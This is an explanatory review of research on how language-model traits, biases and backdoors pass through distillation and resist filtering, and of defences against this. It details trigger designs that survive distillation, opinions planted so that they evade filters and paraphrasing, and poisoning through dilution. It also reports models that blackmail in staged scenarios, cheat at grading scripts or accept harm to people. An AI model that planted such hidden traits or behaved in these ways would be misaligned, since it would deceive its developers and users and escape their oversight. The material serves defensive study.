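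Only the first row meets the theorem's condition, and it shows by far the strongest transfer. The other rows still show more transfer than chance would produce, so the condition isn't necessary for transfer. Among OLMo models pretrained on different text, starting from the same random weights made no clear difference. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often followed very long training, which also made the students worse at predicting text.

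Feng and colleagues found a similarly large gap between model families. After training on a million sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats, Qwen students named cats in 57 to 80% of answers. A Llama student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

In another experiment, Tang and colleagues got a different result with soft outputs, the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token. The students wrote ordinary text without animal words and learned from these probabilities. A preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and using the same model as teacher and student gave no consistent advantage. But the probabilities included those for animal names. When the researchers used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens and also left out animal names, transfer dropped sharply. Almost none occurred from a 160-million-parameter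 Pythia model to a 410-million-parameter one. Much of the signal was therefore readable in the soft outputs.

Broad prompts also make transfer between models easier. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) note in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* that a bias can cross between models when the teacher answers prompts on many subjects instead of continuing numbers. Researchers have used this to plant opinions, and some Gemini traits also survived filtering of ordinary text.

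Such transfer may rely on faint clues in the meaning of the text. Feng and colleagues examined filtered answers from a teacher that favoured Catholicism, and about one in 200 contained a word such as "grace" or "reverence". In a sample, a stricter language model rejected about half of the answers with such words but only 2% of the others. The researchers then had the same teacher write new answers and filtered them with the stricter model. Students trained on the answers that passed named Catholicism about half as often. Better filtering can help when the meaning of the text carries the trait.

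### A prediction for legible students

These results suggest that a legible student with a different architecture should inherit few traits through unrelated data. A decision tree shares no weights with a neural network, so the derivation doesn't apply to it. The tree may also be unable to express the trait. For example, a tree fitted to the digit network's three extra outputs has no outputs for the digits themselves.

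This is a prediction, as nobody appears to have tested it on a legible student. The results for Pythia and OLMo suggest that a sparse transformer trained from scratch might pick up a little from a dense teacher, but Pythia and OLMo are both dense. The prediction also applies only to unrelated data. If the bank distils its network on loan applications, the postcode rule affects the network's answers directly, and a tree can learn it without any subliminal effect.

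The risk is greater for legible students because people can check what they write. Kim and Lee's translator started from the same weights as the solver, but the derivation doesn't cover it directly because the translator learned from rewards for its own translations. If the bank fine-tuned a copy of its teacher's base model on letters the teacher had written, that setup would meet the main condition for subliminal learning. Checking every letter for mentions of postcodes would not rule out a transferred bias.

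### Blocking a known trait

The simplest defence is to use a student with a different base model from the teacher's, though small effects may remain. Developers who need the same base model can try to control training instead.

Liu and colleagues add a penalty called corridor regularisation. During training they measure how likely the student finds a fixed set of answers and combine these values into one number, $\delta$, for how far it has drifted towards the trait. The loss becomes

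$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{imitation}} + \lambda\big[\max(0,\delta-\tau_{\text{high}})^2 + \max(0,\tau_{\text{low}}-\delta)^2\big]$$

The penalty is zero while $\delta$ stays between the two limits. If the limits are −0.1 and 0.1 and the student's $\delta$ drifts to 0.3, the penalty is $0.04\lambda$. The developers must know the trait in advance to build the measure.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues, 2026) proposes liminal training, which doesn't require that knowledge. It penalises the student for moving its output probabilities away from the base model's. The penalty is strong in the first pass through the data and gradually weakens after that. Kitkana and Arora tried the same idea on the digit classifier.

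| Defence and measure | Without it | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor regularisation: misaligned answers | 29.55% | 6.45% |
| Liminal training, number sequences: average rise in the animal's probability | 3.0 points | 0.2 points |
| Liminal training, maths reasoning: average rise in the animal's probability | 3.32 points | 0.85 points |
| Liminal training, digit classifier: accuracy | 55.28% | 48.97% |

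Liminal training only slightly reduced students' accuracy gains in the maths setting, from 23.0 points to 22.2. It worked better than paraphrasing the data or freezing some layers. In the digit classifier, it mostly delayed the transfer, which sped up again as the penalty faded.

Feng and colleagues' results show that not every such penalty protects against transfer. After training on 10,000 sequences from the cat-loving teacher, a rank-128 student named cats 0% of the time without a penalty on large weight changes and 78% of the time with one. This doesn't contradict liminal training, which penalises changes in outputs, and Feng and colleagues chose the penalty strength that gave the most transfer. But developers still have to test a penalty before relying on it, which is hard to do for a trait that nobody knows about.

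### Finding an unknown trait

In October 2026, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, published a method for that situation, called STIFLE. It assumes that a teacher's trait affects everything it writes in much the same way, while each subject calls for different skills:

1. Have the teacher write several datasets on different tasks.
2. Fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each, and record the change in weights $\Delta_j$.
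3. Compute the average change $\bar\Delta$ and the matrix $S$ of how the changes vary and covary between datasets.
4. Estimate the trait's direction as $\hat u = S^{-1}\bar\Delta / \lVert S^{-1}\bar\Delta\rVert$.
5. Exaggerate the model's change along $\hat u$ and see what it starts to talk about.

Suppose three datasets move the student by 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9 along the trait's direction, and by 10, 4 and 4 along a skill's direction. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so it points mostly towards the skill. The variances are 0.0067 and 8, and the changes along the two directions don't covary. Dividing each average by its variance gives 150 for the trait and 0.75 for the skill, so the estimate points almost exactly towards the trait.

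Egan and colleagues tested this with animal preferences and seven new tasks. When they exaggerated the direction, the model mentioned the animal in answers to unrelated questions. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no effect on the tasks. However, the method always returns a direction, even if there is no trait. It can also fail if the trait varies a lot between datasets or is useful for the tasks. If the bank's network were a language model, analysts could try this without first suspecting postcodes, but a rule about loans may be expressed less uniformly than a preference for owls.

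Hu and colleagues' method, SALVE, needs only the data and the base model. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains 128 vectors, which take the place of a system prompt, so that the model predicts the teacher's numbers as well as possible. It then prompts the model to write out its system prompt in words, and keeps the sentences that best predict the data. The recovered prompt named the teacher's favourite animal in 18 of 20 runs, while seven standard prompt-search methods never named it.

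SALVE sometimes recovered the trait even when a student trained on the data in the ordinary way did not acquire it. It can therefore identify a trait from numbers in which human readers can't see it, although the method suits teachers whose trait came from a prompt. Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, examine the trained student instead of the data. Their "weight lens" identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone, including traits that did not appear in the images the student helped to generate.

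### Random numbers without a teacher

A student can also acquire a preference from numbers that no model wrote. Long and Paulo (*Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, November 2026) trained a small Llama model to continue lists with numbers from an ordinary random number generator. They estimated how strongly training on each number would push the model towards naming elephants as its favourite animal. Then they retrained the original model on the same lists but excluded from the loss the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants.

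The model's rate of naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out the numbers that favoured elephants reduced it to almost zero, and leaving out a random selection made little difference. The most effective numbers varied between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed.

Every number was random, and there was no teacher model that loved elephants. An auditor who traced the data to its source would find nothing wrong. To explain the preference for elephants, she would need a record of which numbers were skipped during training.

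## Gemini traits that survived filtering

In the owl experiments, researchers chose the trait, so they knew what to test for. Developers of commercial models also have to deal with traits that nobody planned. Many of these arise in supervised fine-tuning, when a pretrained model learns to imitate example answers. Other models often write those answers, which makes this stage a form of distillation.

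Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, from June 2026, shows that much of Gemini's safety behavior depends on supervised fine-tuning. The company's interpretability team gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, and the resulting models behaved much like the finished products on tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. In a second study, published the same month, the team investigated why deleting the fine-tuning examples that show a bad trait often fails to remove it.

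### Three traits and their tests

Google DeepMind chose three traits that Gemini shows after supervised fine-tuning.

| Trait | Test | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Negative emotion | Tell the model repeatedly that it is wrong | Average intensity of the emotion it expresses, from 0 to 10 |
| Date doubt | Ask for summaries of documents dated 2026, with 800 prompts | Share of responses that doubt it is really 2026, in the reasoning or the answer |
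| Blackmail | Put the model in a staged scenario where it could blackmail someone | Share of runs in which it does |

Another model assigned all the scores, and there is some evidence that such scores are reliable for the emotion test. The original version of that test comes from *Gemma Needs Help* (Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders, 2026) and includes unsolvable number puzzles and up to seven rejections in a row. In that paper, a second model re-scored 260 responses, and 78% of its scores were within one point of the first model's. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 7 for apologising for its "persistent and frankly astounding inability to solve this puzzle".

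The blackmail test adapts a scenario from Anthropic in which an AI agent with access to a company's email learns of an affair. Google DeepMind calls it "highly contrived", so the scores are a poor guide to how Gemini behaves in ordinary use. Date doubt may not be specific to Gemini. A reader of the Google DeepMind study ran a quick test on Gemma, Google's family of open models, and found only slightly more date doubt than in a Qwen model.

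### Same prompts, different teachers

To find where the traits came from, the team compared Gemini's fine-tuning with that of OLMo 3, an open model that shows none of them:

1. Draw 10,000 random prompts from OLMo's fine-tuning data and keep them fixed.
2. Collect four sets of answers to these prompts. One is the set OLMo originally learned from, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The others come from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1.
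3. Train a separate copy of the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on each set.
4. Test all four students, and the teachers where possible, for the three traits.

The students share the same starting weights and prompts, so any large difference between them must come from the answers. If a trait appeared in all four students, the cause would be Gemini's pretraining or prompts that leave the relevant behaviour open.

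After filtering, students still doubted the date and blackmailed when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but not when the other teachers had. The students' scores broadly followed their teachers', though the students doubted the date less and blackmailed more.

Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when OLMo's prompts replaced Gemini's usual ones, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. The team suspects the cause is something specific to Gemini's fine-tuning prompts or the answers to them, but did not investigate. Pretraining also seems to matter, because OLMo scored significantly lower than Gemini 3 Flash after training on OLMo's data.

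OLMo is a weak comparison for blackmail because it hardly ever noticed the opportunity, but that doesn't fully explain the result for Gemini 3 Flash. After training on OLMo's answers, Gemini 3 Flash noticed the opportunity slightly less often than the other students, but it was also the least likely to blackmail when it did notice.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

The team then mixed Gemini's and OLMo's answers to find out which ones mattered. They used a model to find 734 prompts (about 7% of the total) where either answer mentioned a date, and 540 (about 5%) where either answer involved role-play.

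For date doubt, the weighted average in the last column below is a simple model of what might be happening. Suppose the student's rate of date doubt is

$$\text{rate} = \frac{\sum_i w_i g_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $g_i$ is 1 if Gemini wrote answer $i$ and 0 if it came from OLMo's data. The weight $w_i$ is 1 for date prompts and 0.01 for all others.

| Answers to the 734 date prompts | Answers to the other 9,266 | Date doubt in the experiment | Weighted average |
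| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini's | Gemini's | Present | 100% |
| Deleted | Gemini's | Present | 100% |
| OLMo's | Gemini's | Absent | 11% |
| Gemini's | OLMo's | Present | 89% |
| Deleted | OLMo's | Absent | 0% |

Under this explanation, deleting the date prompts changes nothing because the remaining answers all come from Gemini. Replacing them works because the new answers teach the student a different way to treat dates. The explanation also predicts that the student's doubt about dates rises steadily as Gemini's share of randomly mixed answers grows, as the team found.

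Blackmail showed the same contrast for the role-play prompts. The team thinks Gemini blackmails because it tends to play along with roles, and that the student inherits this tendency. But nearly every other subset they tried also affected blackmail. For example, the blackmail rate rose when they used Gemini's answers on just 89 prompts from a safety dataset, where either answer was a refusal. Role-play may therefore be only one of several ways the student picks up blackmail. The team mostly guessed which subsets to test, so they could have missed others that also affect it.

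Replacing answers is also a better way to locate a cause than deleting them. If any large enough sample of Gemini's answers produces a trait, deleting a few will not reveal this, and deleting most leaves a small dataset that the student may overfit. Replacement can change any number of answers while keeping the prompts and the size of the dataset the same. It also changes the student more than deletion does, so the effect is easier to measure.

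### What the remaining answers might carry

The weighted average doesn't explain why answers that never mention a date should encourage date doubt at all. Some of them may show the trait too mildly for the filter to catch. For instance, a Gemini answer might hedge slightly about recent events, and the student might generalise from that to open disbelief.

The student may also infer a whole persona from the answers that remain after filtering. Pretraining exposes a model to many kinds of character, and fine-tuning may teach it which one to be. If doubting the date fits that character, the student may do it without having seen an example. The student might also learn that it is Gemini and then imitate what it has read about Gemini.

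*Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred* provides some evidence for the first step of that last route. It found that OLMo-3-32B identified as GPT 70.5% of the time after training on GPT-4o's answers, compared with 45.5% after training on answers written by people. But if learning to identify as Gemini transferred all of Gemini's traits, negative emotion should also have followed the teacher, and it did not.

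The prompts could also be responsible, either because they don't cover the tested situations or because some of them make the student generalise strangely. For date doubt and blackmail, the teacher swap largely rules this out, since the prompts stayed the same while the teacher changed. It also rules out the idea that pretraining had fixed these two traits in Gemini 3 Flash.

The team counts its results as evidence against subliminal learning, which works best when teacher and student share starting weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash do not share starting weights. The teachers' and students' scores also don't match, which suggests that students don't simply copy whatever traits their teacher has.

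This is a good argument against the mechanism in the previous section's derivation, but a weaker one against the broader idea that a trait can travel in features of the text that no reader would connect with it. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) show how odd such features can be. They trained a small Qwen model on maths answers that put the final result in a box, and the model then boxed 10.3% of its answers to other kinds of question. When they added a sentence to the training answers describing each question as one of a larger set, the figure rose to 62.5%. They have no explanation for this. A filter that looked for boxes outside maths would not have flagged that sentence.

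### The same failure in open models

Another researcher later repeated parts of the study with open models. In the basic experiment, a teacher model answered 20,000 prompts from OLMo's distribution, and the researcher fine-tuned a student from a different model family on the answers.

In the emotion experiment, the teacher was Gemma 3 27B and the student was Qwen3.5-9B-Base. A filter removed the 1,011 examples that scored 1 or higher out of 10 for negative emotion. The student still averaged 0.68 on the emotion test, more than a control student trained on a Llama model's answers. Combining several passes of the filter removed almost twice as many examples but lowered the average only to 0.63. The inherited trait was much milder than the teacher's, and most of the increase came from scores of 1 and 2.

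Negative emotion followed the teacher here, although it mostly had not in Gemini 3 Flash. The models differ in both experiments, so it isn't clear why.

The researcher also tested the persona explanation by removing all answers that mentioned Google, Gemma or related names. The student stopped identifying as Gemma but expressed just as much negative emotion. This is fairly strong evidence that the student could acquire the trait without identifying as Gemma.

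For blackmail, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed in nearly every run. The behavior did not transfer to Qwen3.5-9B-Base, but the blackmail rate rose in Nemotron 3 Super, a larger model that had already been post-trained. For censorship, the teacher was Qwen3.5-9B, which denied about 44% of documented facts on topics sensitive to the Chinese government, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B.

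| | Blackmail in Nemotron | Denial of facts in Llama |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before distillation | 4.7% | About 1% |
| After distillation | 25.8% | Over 30% |
| After deleting examples related to the trait | 26.2% | About 35% |
| With a different teacher's answers on related prompts | 8.7% | About 5% |

The last row covers two slightly different changes. For blackmail, the researcher replaced the answers to 844 role-play prompts with Qwen's. For censorship, the researcher added 660 new prompts about China with answers from Gemma. When the answers to those prompts came from Qwen instead, the denial rate rose to 48%.

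The censorship result is more surprising because there was almost nothing to delete: a classifier flagged only 4 of the 20,000 examples as sensitive. Early follow-up work suggests that more general political content may carry the trait, which would fit the explanation that mild examples escape the filter.

The replication could not test date doubt. None of the Gemma and Gemini models the researcher tried, including several recent Gemini Flash models, expressed any, so the test may have been too weak to detect it.

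The company CTGT found no transfer of censorship in a narrower setting. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that CTGT used DeepSeek V4 Flash to train other models for financial tasks. CTGT's founder, writing as cgorlla, gives the details in *Distilling DeepSeek into GPT-OSS doesn't transfer censorship. Try it*. CTGT wrote 152 pairs of prompts that matched a Chinese topic with a similar one from elsewhere, such as the Great Leap Forward with the Holodomor. On the core political pairs, DeepSeek's scores for the two topics differed by 45 points on a 100-point scale. Distillation changed each student model's gap by at most one point.

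Readers objected that finance examples were unlikely to carry political censorship. CTGT replied that this was the point, because companies often distil models for one narrow task. The two results are compatible because the Llama student learned from 20,000 answers on many subjects, while CTGT's students learned from a few hundred on finance. As Semafor notes, CTGT tested only one pairing of models and did not establish why the censorship failed to transfer.

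### When filtering does work

Filtering can work well if the trait comes from a distinct part of the data. In another 2026 experiment, researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7% of the time. The researchers then had a language model score every example and removed the 6,000 with the worst scores, which included 97% of the risky advice. When they retrained on the remaining examples, the misaligned answers disappeared.

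The same researchers had much less success removing broad habits that OLMo 3 shows after ordinary fine-tuning, such as validating users' feelings or presenting both sides of an argument. They tried several ways of finding the responsible examples and removed the top 10% or 25%. Except for refusals, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Training only on programming problems also produced many of the habits.

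The OLMo result is weaker evidence of hidden transfer than the Gemini study. The researchers found that many of the habits were already present before fine-tuning, so fine-tuning may only have turned OLMo into an assistant that displays them. A reader who tried to reproduce the result for bold text also found that removing bold text from the right examples did help. Pretraining alone can't explain date doubt and blackmail in Gemini 3 Flash, because both went away when another teacher wrote the answers.

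When developers have already identified a trait, adding examples of the behaviour they want seems to be the better remedy. Soligo and colleagues trained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses to prefer the calm response in each pair to the frustrated one. The share of its responses that showed strong frustration fell from 35% to 0.3%.

### Correct answers can carry a disposition

None of these students was legible. The most relevant evidence for a legible student that writes solutions comes from *Imprinting* (Tang and Yen, 2026), which filtered the teacher's answers for correctness, much as a verifier would.

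They trained two versions of Qwen3-32B with opposite dispositions. One tended to accept a risk of harm to people in order to achieve its goal, while the other tended to avoid the harm. Both then answered science and technology questions that had nothing to do with safety. Tang and Yen kept only correct answers to the same set of questions and trained students with different base models on them. They tested the students on workplace scenarios that set an operational goal against a stated risk to people:

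| Student | Avoids harm after learning from the harm-accepting teacher | Avoids harm after learning from the harm-avoiding teacher |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 58.7% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 28.1% | 51.5% |

The Granite result is the cleaner test because Granite comes from IBM and the teachers come from Alibaba. Transfer was weaker and less consistent when the teachers were versions of a Mistral model.

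As in the owl experiments, part of the signal lay in divergence tokens, where the two teachers' next words would differ. These made up about 2% of the text and were often ordinary words such as "how" or "rather". Leaving them out of the training loss reduced the gap between the two Granite students from 23.5 to 9.5 percentage points, and between the Qwen students from 27.7 to 19.6. Paraphrasing the answers with another model did not eliminate the effect.

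This limits the protection a different base model provides. It also means that checking solutions is not enough to keep a teacher's disposition out of a prover. A person could verify every solution in the training data and every solution the prover later writes, and would still need a separate test of the prover's behaviour to learn how it would weigh harm to people against a goal.

A decision tree fitted to loan scores is less exposed because it outputs only loan decisions. The bank could still swap teachers to find out where a rule in its tree came from. It would have a second network score the same applications, fit a new tree to those scores, and compare the two trees. If only the first tree had the postcode branch, the branch probably came from the first network's scores. But if both networks had learned from the same lending records, they might share the postcode rule, and the branch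 would then appear in both trees.

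## Backdoors and suppressed abilities

Gemini's doubt about the date left at least faint traces in the answers its students learned from. A teacher can also have a disposition that doesn't show in its answers at all during distillation. A backdoor, for example, stays inactive without its trigger, and an ability can stay hidden if developers have trained the model not to use it. Students usually inherit neither, but there are important exceptions.

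### A trigger the student never sees

Suppose a dishonest employee has trained the bank's network to approve anyone who asks for exactly £13,337. The network's score for an application $x$ is then

$$f(x) = f_0(x) + b\,t(x)$$

where $f_0$ is the score without the backdoor, $t(x)$ is 1 if the application asks for that amount and 0 otherwise, and $b$ is the size of the boost. If nobody in the distillation data asked for £13,337, the student gets exactly the scores an honest network would have given. None of them depends on $b$, so the student can't learn it.

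Made-up applicants would not help much. If their loan amounts are spread evenly over 50,000 whole-pound values, a sample of 21,600 has only a 35% chance of including a request for £13,337, and a single applicant is rarely enough to produce a branch in a tree.

De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, tested this with language models. They took six backdoored versions of Llama 2, each of which complied with harmful requests more often when its trigger was present. They distilled each into a clean 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which learned from the teacher's full probabilities on Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. Then they tried 300 harmful requests with and without the trigger.

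| Trigger | Teacher complies, with trigger | Student complies, with trigger | Student complies, without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One rare word | 23.3% | 0.7% | 3.0% |
| Any of several rare words | 10.3% | 4.3% | 4.3% |
| Several words together | 36.7% | 3.7% | 4.3% |
| A phrase giving the year | 21.0% | 5.7% | 3.7% |
| A chosen topic | 19.3% | 5.0% | 2.0% |
| A word added at the end | 93.3% | 2.0% | 1.3% |

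The largest difference the trigger makes in any student is 3 percentage points, or nine responses out of 300. The trigger words are rare or absent in Alpaca's instructions. Attackers choose rare words so that nobody sets off the backdoor by accident, but their rarity also keeps the backdoor from reaching the student.

Image classifiers behave similarly. *INK* (2023) tested four existing image backdoors under several distillation set-ups, and all four mostly failed to reach the student.

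### Triggers that leave a trace

The formula above assumes that planting a backdoor changes nothing else, but De Muri and colleagues also built a backdoor that affects ordinary outputs. Its trigger combines words that are common separately but rarely appear together. The full trigger almost never appears during distillation, so the teacher's answers look normal. But each word on its own slightly raises the probability of the planted behaviour, and a student that matches the teacher's probabilities can learn those increases.

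For example, suppose a teacher gives a forbidden answer a probability of 0.1%, and each of three words adds 2 to the answer's log-odds. One word raises the probability to 0.7%, which people reading the teacher's answers would hardly notice. An additive student would learn all three increases and add them up, so the three words together would raise the probability to 29%. Its graphs would show the three increases.

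In the main experiments, the teacher was Llama 3.1 8B and the student Llama 3.2 3B. When the attacker had prepared for Alpaca and the student trained on it, the student complied with 23.9% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. The highest figure was 59.9%, for a student trained on real chatbot conversations by an attacker who had prepared for three datasets. De Muri and colleagues also tried other pairs of models on Alpaca, with either compliance or answering in French as the planted behaviour:

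| Teacher and student | Complies, with / without trigger | Answers in French, with / without trigger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B to Qwen2.5 3B | 63.3% / 45.3% | 49.7% / 1.7% |
| Llama 2 7B to Llama 2 7B | 25.3% / 5.1% | 62.8% / 1.9% |
| Llama 2 7B to Mistral 7B | 20.7% / 21.1% | 68.6% / 3.3% |

De Muri and colleagues count all of these as transfer, but the Mistral student complied with harmful requests just as often without the trigger. It seems to have lost some of its safety training rather than gained a backdoor. The French results are much clearer and show that a backdoor can pass between models from different companies.

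Another test supports their explanation. They removed every Alpaca instruction containing any of the trigger words, then gradually put these instructions back. The backdoor transferred more strongly as they did so, and most of the effect came from instructions with only one trigger word.

*INK* also presents a backdoor that survives distillation. Its trigger is based on features that natural images already contain, so the teacher gives wrong labels to some ordinary images, and the student learns from those labels. The backdoor worked about as well in the students as in the teacher, and sometimes better.

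Ge and colleagues' *Anti-Distillation Backdoor Attacks* (2021) presents an earlier attack on image classifiers. According to De Muri and colleagues, the attacker refines the trigger using stand-in students and must know exactly which data the real student will train on. *BackWeak* (2025) questions whether many such attacks involve real backdoors, because their triggers are strong enough to fool even clean models. If a trigger would also fool a student distilled from a clean teacher, its success does not show that the student inherited anything. *BackWeak* concludes that the transfer of genuine backdoors is "fundamentally delicate".

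### Distillation as a cure

Distillation might also repair a backdoored model if the clean data leaves out the trigger. In 2021, Li and colleagues proposed one such method, neural attention distillation. The developer fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored network on a small clean dataset, then uses this copy as a teacher and trains the original network to match its attention maps, which show where in an image the teacher's middle layers respond most strongly.

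*BackWeak* discusses this defence and concedes that genuine backdoors are fragile against thorough attempts to remove them. But the defence depends on clean data, and two other results show how that condition can fail.

Ma (2025), in *How to Backdoor Image Knowledge Distillation*, altered the distillation images but not the teacher. The altered images contained a trigger, and the clean teacher already assigned them to the attacker's target class. The student learned to associate the trigger with that class, while its accuracy on ordinary images stayed competitive. A student can therefore acquire a backdoor while learning from a clean teacher if someone else supplies the distillation images.

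*Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) found that backdoors can also transfer when developers lack the teacher's original training data and train the student on synthetic or unrelated images instead. One possible reason is that some methods generate images by searching for ones that the teacher classifies confidently, and that search could rediscover something like the trigger. The paper's defence reduced the transfer while keeping similar performance on the normal task.

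Adding clean data can also make poisoned data more harmful. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, from November 2026, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks. Each example had a system prompt saying that the model's only goal was to pass the grading script. With that prompt, the model gave misaligned responses 7% of the time, about as often as before training. When they diluted the cheating examples to 20% of the data by adding honest examples with an ordinary prompt, the rate under the grading-script prompt rose to 16%.

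Their explanation is that the programming task and the special prompt always appear together in the poisoned data, so the model can attribute the cheating to the task. Adding honest examples of the same kind of task makes the special prompt the better predictor of cheating, so it becomes a trigger. The experiments used small models and specially constructed datasets, so it isn't clear how often such triggers arise by accident. But the result means a dataset that looks harmless when tested alone may be harmful when mixed with other data.

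### An opinion that survives paraphrasing

In the owl experiments, number sequences rarely carried a preference between unrelated models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger transfer with ordinary text. The teachers, Gemma 3 12B and GPT-4.1, answered Alpaca's 52,000 instructions with a system prompt telling them to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. They also had to be brief, which left little room for praise. The researchers then removed every answer that matched any of about 100 telltale patterns or that a language model rated as even slightly favourable.

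The remaining examples looked like a dataset for teaching concise answers. One answer in the pro-UK set, for instance, converts 15°C to 59°F. The four main students were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma 3 12B and OLMo 2 13B, and students picked up the teacher's opinion in nearly every combination of teacher, student and target. Students trained on answers from a teacher without the opinion almost never named the target as their favourite.

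The researchers next tried to clean the data further. One defence was a language model that knew the target, the method and the teacher. Another had a different model paraphrase every answer. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 named the target as its favourite after training on Gemma's answers:

| Target | 10% of answers removed at random | Informed filter | Paraphrasing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
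| Catholicism | 64% | 66% | 44% |
| Reagan | 80% | 64% | 60% |
| Stalin | 33% | 22% | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 50% | 56% | 44% |

The informed filter flagged at most 5.8% of the answers. One flagged answer, a list of easily forgotten party supplies, included "bin liners", which the paraphraser changed to "trash bags". Paraphrasing cut the figure for Reagan from 78% to 24% in GPT-4.1 mini, so Draganov and colleagues are too pessimistic about it when they call the effect of even their strongest defences marginal. Still, no defence removed the opinions consistently.

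Transfer varied a lot between models. Three more student models learned from 20,000 of Gemma's answers. Qwen3 14B named Reagan 96% of the time but Catholicism only 12%, while Gemma 4 12B named Reagan 6% of the time and Catholicism 38%.

Draganov and colleagues suspect that models learn similar associations from their pretraining text, such as between certain turns of phrase and Britain. Students from different model families could then pick up the same hints. Open-ended prompts, such as a request for a story, leave more room for these hints than a sum does. In support of this explanation, training on 5,000 answers to very open-ended prompts made a student name Catholicism more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for the same number of answers to moderately open-ended prompts.

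The share of planted answers mattered more than their number, since 2,000 among 5,000 worked about as well as 4,000 among 10,000. This fits the weighted average used earlier for Gemini's date doubt. The average doesn't fit so easily with what happened when the researchers steered a teacher's activations towards a target and left the answers unfiltered. Those answers openly expressed the opinion but usually transferred it less well.

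The opinion is easier to find in the student than in the data. When the researchers asked students directly about their preferences, a language model flagged a problem in every test of the ordinary pro-Reagan attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. In another version of the attack, the student favours Catholicism mainly when the question mentions Reagan. This version also survived filtering and paraphrasing, and direct questions revealed it much less often.

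In this conditional version, the teacher had no backdoor, and half of the training prompts contained subtle hints of Reagan paired with subtle hints of Catholicism. The result therefore doesn't show that a backdoor can transfer through clean data.

### Finding the planted answers

A filter that examines answers one at a time will miss a hint too weak to recognise in any of them, but averaging over the whole dataset can reveal it. Suppose the planted opinion shifts some measure of British style by 0.05 standard deviations per answer. Over 10,000 answers, the random variation in the average shrinks to 0.01 standard deviations, so the shift is five times as large as the variation.

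Jürß and Liò (2026), in *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, use this idea. They turn each answer $a$ into a vector $\phi(a)$ that represents its meaning, subtract the vector for a clean model's answer to the same prompt $q$, and average the differences over the dataset $D$:

$$\Phi(D) = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(q,a)\in D}\big[\phi(a) - \phi(a_{\text{clean}}(q))\big]$$

Then they looked for the 20 words or names closest to the result in a large list of candidates. When they had a clean version of the teacher, the 20 included a term related to the planted opinion in 97% of cases and a term related to one of the other opinions in 7%. When they didn't know the teacher, they compared the dataset with the average of two other models' answers, and the figures were 57% and 11%.

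The method tends to find the general subject instead of the exact target, so it sometimes confuses Reagan with Stalin. It also can't distinguish praise from criticism, and it doesn't identify which answers to remove. Jürß and Liò tested it only on datasets in which every answer came from a biased teacher.

*GhostBusters* (Rosser, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, late November 2026) addresses both problems. Its method, GradDiff, identifies the planted trait without needing a description of it. The available figures for removing the trait come from an AI-written satirical summary, Barlark's *Researchers Find the Ghost, Admit It Only Haunts the Lab* (2026), so they deserve some caution. According to that summary, GradDiff labelled the four datasets as British spelling, devotional language, US politics and Soviet history.

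To test removal, the researchers used 4,000 planted answers, each with a clean counterpart. Replacing the 1% that their best method ranked as most influential reduced mentions of the target from 63% to 31%. Mentions fell to 54% when a language model chose the 1%, and to 61% when the choice was random. If these figures are right, a small share of the answers accounts for much of the opinion, even though those answers don't look suspicious.

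Replacing answers generally worked better than deleting them, as in Google DeepMind's experiments. But removal required knowing the planted opinion, and the methods were slow and expensive. Gemma 3 12B was both teacher and student, so the figures don't show whether removal works as well when the two come from different model families.

### Fresh weights and forgotten abilities

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that distillation can lose something the original model had. Unlearning means training a finished model to stop using an ability, such as recalling knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Current methods mostly suppress the ability, so a little fine-tuning brings it back.

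Lee and colleagues measured this with a relearning test. They fine-tuned each model on examples of the unwanted ability for 500 steps at several learning rates, then judged the model by its result at the learning rate that restored the ability most. In one setting, a model with 100 million parameters had to keep English and lose Korean. In another, a model had to keep addition and subtraction and lose multiplication and division.

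The researchers began with an ideal case. They trained a model that had never seen the unwanted material, then trained two other models to match its outputs almost perfectly, on both wanted and unwanted subjects. One of these started from a model that had the unwanted ability, and the other from random weights. In the relearning test, the first recovered the ability quickly, while the second learned it about as slowly as the model that had never seen the material.

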